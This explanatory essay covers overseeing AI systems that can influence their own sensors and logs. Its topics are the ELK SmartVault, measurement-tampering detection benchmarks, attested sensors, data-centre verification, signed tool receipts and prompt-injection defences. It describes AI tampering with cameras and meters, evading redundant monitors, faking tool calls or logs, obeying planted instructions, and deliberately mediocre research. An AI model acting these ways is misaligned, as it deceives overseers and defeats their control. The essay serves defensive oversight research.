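Someone who oversees an AI system running a warehouse or a power plant relies on cameras, meters and logs, and the AI may be able to affect all of them. The AI is then in much the same position as the homeowner, who controls part of the input pipeline and is judged on what comes out of it. An adjuster who doubts a photograph can go and look at the roof, but the overseer can rarely check the AI's work directly, because the AI takes too many actions and some are too complicated to follow.

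In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when needed to reduce risk. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. Even an overseer with a stop button lacks those means if the AI controls what the screens show.

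### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI operates its sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does.

The AI has a predictor that takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate such videos by whether the diamond looks safe, and the developers train a model to imitate their ratings. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video this model rates highest.

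This procedure rates only the video, not the state of the diamond itself. If one sequence traps the thief and another lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing copy, the two videos look the same and get the same rating. A sequence that feeds the camera a false image also gets that rating. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anybody, because the search favours videos that look good, much as a dishonest customer might make a dozen forgeries and send the most convincing one.

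One remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps watching each other. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every sensor. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers having another AI help design new sensors or experiments that would expose tampering, and gives counterexamples that its author thinks would defeat this too.

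Christiano and colleagues prefer to train the AI to report facts that it knows but the camera doesn't show, an approach called eliciting latent knowledge. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the AI's predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The developers could add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and train it on simple cases where people know the answer.

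Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple cases people are right, so the two reporters agree and the training can't separate them. When a plan fools people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people make mistakes in the training examples, the training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

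### Tampering as a detection problem

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied part of this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means that an AI system makes measurements show success without achieving the outcome they were meant to measure. The team built four text datasets in which several yes-or-no measurements usually reflect the truth but sometimes all show the same false result. They did not train an AI to tamper with the measurements.

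| Collection | What the text describes | Measurements | The truth behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a simulated vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description | Whether the diamond is still there |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Whether the money is in the account |
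| Text properties | Rules for rewriting a passage if it meets certain conditions | Whether the new version has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Whether the passage meets the last condition |
| Function correctness | A small program and its tests | Whether each test passes | Whether the program is correct |

Each collection has a trusted part, made of simple cases where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder, untrusted part where the true outcomes are withheld from the detector. The detector has to separate real successes from fakes among the untrusted cases where every measurement is positive. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs used for training in the diamond collection, 40% were real successes and 10% were fakes, so one in five of the programs with all-positive measurements was a fake.

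All the detectors started from a language model trained to predict the measurements. Most added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. One probe learned from cases where the measurements disagreed. For example, if the vault contains something as hard and shiny as a diamond but its description mentions no diamond, something has probably interfered. The probe can learn how interference shows up in the internal numbers and then check for it in cases where the measurements agree. Another probe learned to tell unfamiliar successes from trusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than real successes. A third was trained on the internal numbers after information about the measurements had been deleted from them.

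Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUC in telling real successes from fake ones, and compared it with a detector trained on the true answers. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the probe trained on disagreements did best. On text properties, it also beat the baselines but scored well below the detector trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. The paper contradicts itself about the diamond programs and the stories. According to its discussion, some methods almost matched the detector trained on the true answers, but according to its results section, none came close.

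Nobody had adapted these texts to get past the detectors. An AI that learned from experience which actions raised an alarm would be harder to catch, like the forger who can run the insurer's detector at home.

### Why tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts

Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than most of what an AI might know but not report. One reason is that failed attempts leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of the two cameras pointed at the diamond, the pictures won't match.

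How much evidence an AI's tampering leaves depends on how often it fails. Suppose an AI attacks two cameras filming the same scene and succeeds against each with probability *s*, independently. The pictures disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), and both are false with probability *s*². At a success rate of 50%, overseers see two disagreements for every complete deception. At 99%, they see about one for every 50. A more capable AI therefore leaves fewer failures to train a detector on. To get around this, Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a model to tamper in a safer test environment.

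Their other reason is that tampering changes why the measurements agree. When the diamond is in place, the cameras show matching views because they are pointed at the same object. A tamperer has to produce the match some other way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason for a prediction in trusted cases, then testing whether it still applies in a new one. Normally, a diamond looks the same from one moment to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of video, the picture stays the same for a different reason.

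This would work even where people can't see the difference, provided somebody can define "reason" precisely enough for a computer to test it. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition when it published the idea, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

Roger and colleagues call their optimism speculative, and in two of their four datasets failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. A detector that looks for signs of attempted tampering also struggles when someone other than the AI tampers. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them, the detector may pick up the same signs and penalize the AI for the defense. Even so, the best guess in the accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, is that measurement tampering is the most important and tractable class of the wider problem. *Measurement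 tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* reports that researchers studying the general task of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one had not found techniques that reliably improve results.

### What later detectors have achieved

Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on models trained to behave normally in some situations and abnormally in others. The detectors were trained on easy, correctly labelled examples and then tested on harder ones. Some separated the two kinds of behaviour very well, but performance varied greatly between models and tasks, and arithmetic was among the easier tasks. The paper concludes that simple methods may work as weak detectors.

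One obstacle is that researchers can't yet isolate the mechanisms they want to compare. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that current tools can identify which internal features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) adds that earlier detectors assume an abnormal mechanism leaves a pattern in the model's internal activity, and that other researchers have shown an adversary can disguise such patterns.

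Friedl (2026) and four co-authors precisely define the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, using diagrams that show what causes what and what an agent can observe. The definition lets researchers say exactly what a solution must achieve, but an overseer who needs to know about the diamond today still has only weak detectors.

### What attested sensors would add

Signed and attested sensors could rule out some of the AI's plans without anyone looking inside the AI. If the vault's cameras attested to their software and signed numbered frames in the sensor, the overseer could detect any false or old footage the AI inserted in transit. This assumes the AI doesn't administer the cameras. An AI that installs their updates and maintains the list of trusted keys has the same power as a PC owner who can replace the signing program.

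One of the fake successes in Roger's diamond collection shows what attested sensors would leave unsolved. The protector has replaced the vault's reports of its shine and contents with fixed false answers, and the robber has swapped the diamond for an equally hard rock. In a real vault, attested sensors would expose the false reports, but they would also sign a correct hardness reading, even though it came from the rock. A signed camera fails in the same way when it is pointed at a screen, which is known as the recapture problem.

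Signatures can't ensure that a camera delivers footage. If the lights go out or the network fails, the overseer gets a gap in coverage rather than a false frame to reject. If the overseer treats gaps as ordinary faults, the AI can easily get around the signatures by causing one.

Oversight can also fail because the owner measures the wrong thing. Roger and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a power plant but hacks the meters, or buys electricity and resells it instead of generating any. An attested meter on the line to the customers would prevent the hacking, but it would accurately record the resold electricity. To catch the reselling, the owner would have to think of installing a meter on the generator or the fuel supply.

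*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a general rule for testing AI systems: a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. For example, a record of every force a robot applied during a test can't support the claim that the robot touches things safely if it leaves out the sensor's calibration, even if the record is signed.

Roger and colleagues point out that measurements cover only concrete results that appear soon after an action. For example, no sensor would reveal that an AI was deliberately doing mediocre research in a field where people can recognize good work only once the whole problem is solved.

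Where a physical measurement is possible, the simplest protection is to keep the AI out of its path. In the experiments of *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), AI agents extract values from the datasheets of electronic components, and an instrumented chamber measures some of the same quantities. Fixed code then compares a prepared list of the datasheets' claims with the chamber's measurements. Neither comes from the agent, so nothing the agent writes can affect the result. If *u* is the uncertainty of the measurement and *t* the tolerance of the claim, the code treats any disagreement smaller than

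√(*u*² + *t*²)

as inconclusive. With an uncertainty of 3 units and a tolerance of 4, a disagreement has to reach 5 units before it counts against the claim. This avoids false accusations, but the same allowance gives a cheat somewhere to hide.

### Sensors on another country's territory

Governments faced a similar problem long before anyone needed to oversee AI. The United States and the Soviet Union considered verifying a ban on nuclear tests by placing seismometers on each other's territory to detect underground explosions. Each device would have spent years in a country with a motive to alter incriminating readings. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described how to deal with this in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988).

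The device can send its readings openly with a cryptographic authenticator, so that the host country can read everything but can't change anything unnoticed. If the readings were encrypted instead, the host would have a foreign device on its territory sending messages it couldn't read. If the authenticator is a message authentication code, the monitoring country also holds the key and could forge readings, so the host could dismiss a real explosion as a fabrication. A digital signature avoids this as long as neither country can extract the private key from the device.

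A buried seismometer tends to record attempts to dig towards it, because digging shakes the ground. Few other sensors have this advantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors check on site, to protect the record of what happens in view. To reduce what can happen out of view, it also examines the design of nuclear facilities, including during construction, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms or piping (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). The agency has still often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own work.

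### Monitoring AI data centres

Baker and colleagues ask how countries could verify an agreement on AI development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that an operator's declared work matches its description and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

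Inspectors using power meters would first have the operator declare its work. They would then re-run random samples on chips they trust and estimate how much computing and electricity all the declared work should have taken. Undeclared work could make the declared tasks seem slower or more power-hungry than expected, or change the pattern of power use over time. The estimates can't be exact, and even if they were accurate to within 3%, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could still hide work on 3,000 of them, enough to count as large-scale by Baker's definition.

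A falsified meter reading should be inconsistent with other measurements around it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) builds a statistical method on the idea that falsifying a reading changes only that reading, while a real change in the measured quantity can also affect everything downstream of it. If a meter shows that the chips are nearly idle but the cooling water carries away as much heat as before, inspectors should suspect the meter.

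Inspectors also need to know that the meters cover all the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to detect anyone removing, adding or modifying them. It also proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and rates this as feasible within two years. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for continuous monitoring of this kind.

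Like a country with a foreign seismometer on its soil, the operator worries that a monitoring device could spy on it. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, open designs that both sides have vetted, scanning the finished devices, and dismantling a random few. The inspectors could use tamper-evident enclosures and suppliers they trust.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't need a processor trusted by both the inspectors and the data centre's operator. A device on the data centre's connections to the outside world hashes everything that passes through. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and a passive optical splitter copies them to the operator, which can then confirm that the device reveals nothing else. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages,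 an approach that Cankaya and colleagues trace partly to a 1984 paper by Simmons. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs, so that neither can choose them.

Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to provide the matching data to a secure facility that checks it. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, checking *k* of them finds at least one with probability

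1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record. That chance falls to 3% if only one in 100,000 is false. The design is therefore better at catching violations that need a lot of traffic, and an operator who only has to send out a single small file would probably escape the sampling. It also can't stop undeclared computing inside the data centre. It can make the results harder to get out, but only if physical monitoring ensures that no other connection exists.

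Most of this equipment remains to be built and tested. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until substantial further research was done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, since large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, without counting Microsoft's staff. These safeguards weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a data centre is doing.

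### Two sensors and the part they share

Suppose inspectors watch a data centre with a power meter and a network tap, and each device misses 5% of attempts to hide undeclared work. If their failures are independent, both devices will miss 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that both send their readings through one computer, which signs them and forwards them to the inspectors. In 2% of attempts the cheat compromises this computer, and neither sensor is then of any use. If *c* is the chance of compromising the shared component, *m* the chance that a single sensor misses an attempt, and *n* the number of sensors, an attempt goes unnoticed with probability

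*c* + (1 − *c*)*mⁿ*

For two sensors this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%, nine times the figure for fully independent sensors.

| Sensors | Nothing shared | Shared part compromised in 2% of attempts | Shared part compromised in 0.2% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 0.21% |

If the sensors share a computer that is easy to compromise, adding a third sensor barely helps, and making the computer ten times harder to compromise helps far more. Shared parts can be hard to spot. Two attested cameras from the same manufacturer may have the same firmware flaw, as all Nikon Z6 III cameras did. Two unrelated sensors may depend on the same clock, the same technician, or the same AI model that summarizes their readings for the overseer.

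Redundant checks help only against the kind of cheating they cover. If inspectors miss 0.25% of undeclared work in known data centres but 20% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat will build a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a verification system as roughly as reliable as its weakest part. They add that different layers can protect each other. For example, someone who wants to compromise a chip's security may need help from engineers, any of whom could report the attempt.

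The percentages assume that attempts are chosen without knowing which will work, but the AI in the vault chooses by predicting which will. Suppose it considers 100 plans for tampering, each with an independent chance of getting past the sensors. The chance that at least one plan would work is 22% with fully independent sensors and 90% with the shared computer. If the AI can tell which plan that is, it needs to carry out only that one, and the overseers never see the other 99. This is why Christiano and colleagues would not rely on adding sensors. An AI that predicted less well would have to try its plans out, and most of them would set off an alarm.

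More sensors also mean more false alarms. If each of the two sensors gives a false alarm on 1% of honest days, the inspectors will face at least one on about seven days a year. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. The owner of the vault can respond more easily, by sending somebody in to test the diamond.

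## AI agents and overseers that rely on tool outputs

Many AI agents learn about the world through tools rather than a camera or meter. These tools are programs that search the web, query a database, read email or run code, and agents often act through them as well. People who oversee such an agent usually read a log of its tool calls. The log has its own input pipeline, and the agent, its operator or a stranger may be able to affect what goes into it.

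### One call, from the model to the log

Suppose the adjuster asks an AI agent how strong the wind was on the homeowner's street on the night of the storm. A language model can't look this up by itself, so it writes a request to call a weather tool, giving the place and the date. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, reads the request and makes the call.

Many runtimes connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports more than 177,000 registered tools. Under MCP, the application that runs the model starts a client, which keeps a connection open to a tool server. The server passes the model's query to an outside data source, such as a weather service's database.

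The database returns a peak gust of 94 km/h, the tool server puts it in a reply, and the runtime adds the reply to the model's input. The model then writes its answer to the adjuster. The runtime logs the request, the reply and the answer, and a week later the agent's overseer, a claims manager, reads the log.

An agent given false data may take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. Acharya and Gupta cite a survey in which the share of tools that change something outside the agent grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that can pay claims, for example, could pay one it shouldn't because of a false wind speed.

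### What could be wrong with the reading

Language models sometimes write that they have used a tool when they haven't, or report success after a failure. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) separates four outcomes that a poorly designed log would combine: the tool ran normally, ran but reported an error, rejected the request before running, or crashed partway through. A crash is the most awkward case because the tool may already have acted, for example by sending a payment.

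The result may also have changed in transit. Perhaps the database sent 49 km/h, and the tool server or the runtime turned it into 94. An encrypted connection protects the data between two programs but not inside either of them.

If a tool or its source supplies false data, the final answer can be wrong even when every later step works perfectly. For example, the station behind a weather tool may be broken, or the tool's author may have written it to invent readings.

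Finally, the reply may carry planted instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. Somebody puts text where the agent will read it, hoping the model will obey it as if the adjuster had written it. The reading may be correct, but the agent then does something nobody at the insurer requested. The tool descriptions given to a model can carry such instructions too. Acharya and Gupta cite a benchmark in which attacks of this kind succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

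These failures need different remedies, and signatures help mainly with the first two. Signatures can also help if the agent itself falsifies the log to appear successful, a form of measurement tampering.

### The fields of a tool receipt

A tool receipt is a signed record of a tool call, including its inputs and output. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime creates one receipt for every call and keeps the signing key away from the model.

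| Field | Content in the weather example | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for this call | Whether a call that the agent cites has a receipt |
| Tool name | The weather tool | Whether the agent used the tool it named |
| Input hash | A hash of the place and date | Whether a saved copy of the request is accurate |
| Output hash | A hash of the raw reply | Whether a saved copy of the reply is accurate |
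| Result count and key facts | One reading, 94 km/h | Whether the agent's answer agrees with the reply |
| Time and duration | When the call ran and for how long | Whether the call came before the answer |
| Signature | A code computed with the runtime's key | Whether the signed fields have changed |

The hashes are useful only to someone who also has the request and the reply. If the insurer keeps the receipts but deletes the replies, the overseer can confirm that the tool returned something but can't tell what, apart from the key facts.

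Basu's signature is a message authentication code. If *i* is the identifier, *n* the tool's name, *x* the input, *y* the output and *T* the time, the runtime uses its secret key *k* to compute

*s* = MAC(*k*, (*i*, *n*, *H*(*x*), *H*(*y*), *T*))

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but this formula includes neither the count nor the key facts. If the formula is right, someone with access to the stored receipts could change 49 to 94 in the key facts without invalidating the signature. The overseer could still catch the change by comparing the key facts with the raw reply, because the signature covers the output hash.

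### Receipts from the agent's runtime

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained errors Basu had inserted, 200 for each of six kinds. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that a tool had found nothing. Its lowest rate was 78.4%, for invented web sources, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%, and the two figures should match because there were equal numbers of each kind of error.

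Looking up an identifier is an exact test, so it is surprising that any invented calls escaped detection. The hard part is probably working out which receipt a sentence refers to. Basu's system asks the model to label each claim with its receipt, and models complied only 85–92% of the time. False alarms would also be common in practice. If one answer in a hundred contained an error, fewer than one alarm in five would be right.

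The check adds about 12 milliseconds to each answer. Basu compares this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can prove a particular model produced an answer. These proofs take minutes per query, and a model that makes up a wind speed would still pass, because the proof verifies only the computation, not whether the wind speed is correct.

Whoever controls a runtime can forge its receipts, and so can anyone who holds the key needed to check the authentication code. The insurer can use such receipts to catch its own agent's mistakes, but they would not settle a dispute with a contractor who ran the agent.

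Maxwell moves the key out of the agent's own process into a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The proxy uses a digital signature instead, so it is safe to let outsiders check its receipts. In 60 live test turns, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. It relies on every call passing through the proxy, and an agent with direct command-line access could act without leaving a receipt. The operator also still controls the proxy.

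*PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, labels each tool result by who reported it. One label covers results that the agent reports itself, which it could have made up, since the design assumes that an adversary fully controls the agent. Another covers results from an independent program that ran the tool on the agent's behalf. With these labels in a log, the claims manager could see which entries have only the agent as their source.

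In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), small auditing models continuously read the receipts and compare the agent's actions with a written statement of what it may do. In 150 test episodes, the system detected violations in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring, and slowed the agent by less than 6.5%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because those detection times, from the paper's table, amount to a 45% reduction, while its text gives 12.4%.

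### Receipts from the receiving service

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the receiving service signs the receipt for a call. The agent and its operator don't have the service's key, so they can't forge its receipts even if they control everything on their own side.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, an agent shows a credential when it calls a service. The credential contains the public key of the agent's owner and the issuer's signature, so the agent can't substitute another key. After answering the call, the service writes a receipt that records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to. Nobody can quietly rewrite the log, because independent witnesses sign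 a running summary of its contents.

If the weather service signed a receipt for its reply, the claims manager could check the reply in the insurer's log against the hash in that receipt. They would not match if the runtime had changed 49 to 94. If the tool server signed instead, the receipt would not cover the database behind it, and a change made between the database and the server would go unnoticed.

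The cryptography adds little overhead. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

A missing receipt could mean that the agent never made the call, that it used a service outside the scheme, or that the log's operator withheld the receipt. If 20 receipts exist and the operator returns only 10, those 10 will still pass every check. Owners can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or by having services publish in several logs. A service could also collude with the agent's operator to sign a false account.

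The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to sign receipts for other people's agents. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

### Signatures from the model provider

An insurer that reaches its model over the internet also has to trust that the answer came from the right company and arrived intact. Guan (2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. Guan proposes *AEX*, in which the provider, or a gateway the user trusts, signs each request together with its response.

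A model's tool call is part of its response, and the tool's output is part of the next request, so the signatures can cover both. They could show that the model issued a call for the wind speed and that the runtime then returned the figure 94, but not that any tool ran in between.

Providers often send a long response in pieces. *AEX* links these in a chain that starts from a value *c*₀ computed from the request. If *h*ᵢ is a hash of the *i*th piece and its number, then

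*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *h*ᵢ)

The provider signs the last value. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes that value, so the signature no longer matches. If a trusted program along the way has to rewrite the request, for example to add a default setting, it signs a statement linking the old version to the new one.

Guan tested a prototype on one computer with a simulated provider. It passed all 60 automated tests, and the median time to check a response ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across scenarios. These results show that the design can work but not how it would perform with a commercial model. Even a valid *AEX* signature doesn't show which version of the model ran, whether the provider added hidden instructions, or whether the answer is true.

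Parts of this idea are already in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic signs its models' reasoning and that Google signs reasoning and tool requests, so that each company can recognize its own material when a customer sends it back. Outsiders can't verify either signature. None of the four vendors Ansari examined protects against tampering with the citations its models attach to search results. The table compares the three kinds of signer.

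| Signer | If the call never happened | If the result changed in transit | Whom the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | The agent can cite no valid receipt | Exposes changes made after the runtime signed | The agent's operator |
| The receiving service | No receipt exists, but receipts can be missing for other reasons | Exposes changes made after the service signed | The service, and the log's operator for a complete set |
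| The model provider | Shows only whether the model requested the call | Shows which result the runtime gave the model | The provider |

### Valid receipts for false answers and planted requests

None of these signers can detect whether the weather station was working. If the station reports a 94 km/h wind on a calm night, the signer still issues a valid receipt for the false reading. In Basu's test, the system marked some answers "Fully Verified", and 98.7% of the claims in those answers were correct. Most of the incorrect claims came from errors in the tools' own data. That figure depends on how reliable the simulated tools were, so it doesn't predict how often a real weather service will be right.

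Planted instructions can get the wrong material signed even when the key is safe, as with the Nikon Z6 III. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposes AttestMCP, which checks each call against a list of tools permitted in that session and adds an authentication code in under 0.1 milliseconds. The code accurately records that the agent made the call but not why, so a call prompted by planted instructions still gets a valid code if the tool is on the list.

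*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested a system in which one AI model extracts the requirements of a task, signs them and hands them to other models. The researchers added a single adversarial line to the text the first model read before signing. Unsafe outcomes rose from seven of 48 tasks to 18 with signatures, and from seven to 20 without them. The researchers had predicted that signing would not protect against this attack.

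A signature can even make a model treat text as authoritative when it shouldn't. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on records that a legitimate program had signed but whose content came from an attacker. Three of the models tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in all 100 trials, and the fourth did so in 62. The paper concludes that a signature establishes who signed a record but not whether its content carries authority. In the weather example, the service is entitled to report wind speeds but not to approve claims, even when its messages are genuine.

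### Filtering text or limiting what it can trigger

One defence is to search each tool's output for planted instructions before the model reads it. Such filters are easy to add to an existing agent and don't restrict what it can do with harmless text. In tests by Maloyan, several layers of defence, including filters, cut the success rate of attacks from 90% to 15–25%, so a persistent attacker still has a good chance of getting one through.

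Other designs assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text and limit the damage. They attach a label to each piece of data showing where it came from. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result *z* keeps the labels of both:

*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*)

If the agent drafts an email using the adjuster's request and the weather service's reply, the email carries the labels of both. Before a tool changes anything, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow weather data to appear in a report but not to determine who receives a payment. A planted instruction could still fool the model into trying to pay a stranger, but the check would block the payment.

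CaMeL, a 2025 design, and a similar system named FIDES label tool replies in this way. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) applies the idea strictly, treating only the user's request as a statement of what the user wants. It aims to prevent tools from changing anything that request did not authorize, even when the model is so compromised that it obeys every planted instruction. This requires trusting the labelling program, the policy, the tools' own code and the channel through which a person approves actions.

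The check works best where the agent can't reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway that runs on a separate machine and decides which tool calls may go ahead. In the test, five models read logs of increasing length that contained a hidden instruction to leak data. Some models refused when the log was short but complied when it was long. The gateway blocked all 12 attempted leaks, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

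Labels make an agent less flexible. The insurer wants the wind speed to influence the payment, so a policy that forbids this would make the agent useless for the job. A compromise is to let through only a number within a plausible range, because a number can't contain instructions. The number can still be wrong, and the label wouldn't reveal the error because it shows only where the number came from.

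Labels also do not protect against a malicious tool. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), *CaMeL* and FIDES are not designed to stop hidden code in a tool from sending stolen data to a destination the tool is allowed to use. The paper describes a signed text-recognition tool built to do this. It leaked data in every trial, under all seven configurations of a defence that restricts what tools can reach.

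Existing evidence doesn't show how much better the restrictive designs are in practice. Across 847 scenarios involving MCP, Maloyan's combined defences, which restrict and isolate tool calls, lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. This reduction of about three quarters is close to what the layered defences achieved, although the two tests used different attacks.

Since each defence addresses only some failures, an insurer would need several. Acharya and Gupta sorted the threats to MCP systems into 23 kinds of attack and found that none of 12 existing defences covered more than 34% of them. Their own design, MCPShield, combines limits on what each tool may do, signed tools, data tracking and rules that apply while the agent runs. They calculated its "theoretical" coverage of 91% by matching its parts to the list of attacks, not by attacking a working system. Coverage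 treats rare and common attacks alike and doesn't measure how reliably a defence stops the attacks it covers, so a narrow defence against the most common attack could be more useful than a broad one.

### A checklist for the overseer

Before relying on an entry in an agent's log, the claims manager can work through four questions in this order.

1. **Who produced this observation?** The answer should be a particular source, such as a named weather station, and not just "the agent" or "a tool". Agents can attach a true statement to the wrong source, for example by crediting a patient's chart with a finding from a medical journal. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) checks for this automatically. On 361 claims from medical agents, it blocked 138 of the 139 that it should have blocked, but also about 67 of the 222 sound ones. A person therefore still has to review what it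 blocks.

2. **Who could alter it before the overseer saw it?** The claims manager should list everyone who controls the source, the tool server, the runtime and the log, and ask which of them would gain from a different answer. Anyone who can write text that the tool returns belongs on the list too, because they could plant instructions. If the agent can edit its own log, an unsigned entry is only the agent's word.

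3. **Who signed it, and at what point?** A signature exposes only changes made after the signer received the data. A receipt from the runtime is enough to catch an honest operator's faulty agent, but if the operator is under suspicion, the claims manager needs one from the service. The signed fields should include the value that matters, or a hash that the claims manager can compare with a saved reply.

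4. **What independent record could contradict it?** For the wind speed, this might be a reading from a nearby airport that the claims manager looks up without using the agent. Two tools that query the same database don't count as independent, for the same reason that two sensors sharing a computer don't. A contradiction found a week later can't bring a payment back, so the agent should hold any large payment until someone has made the comparison. If no independent record exists, the insurer can send someone to look at the roof.
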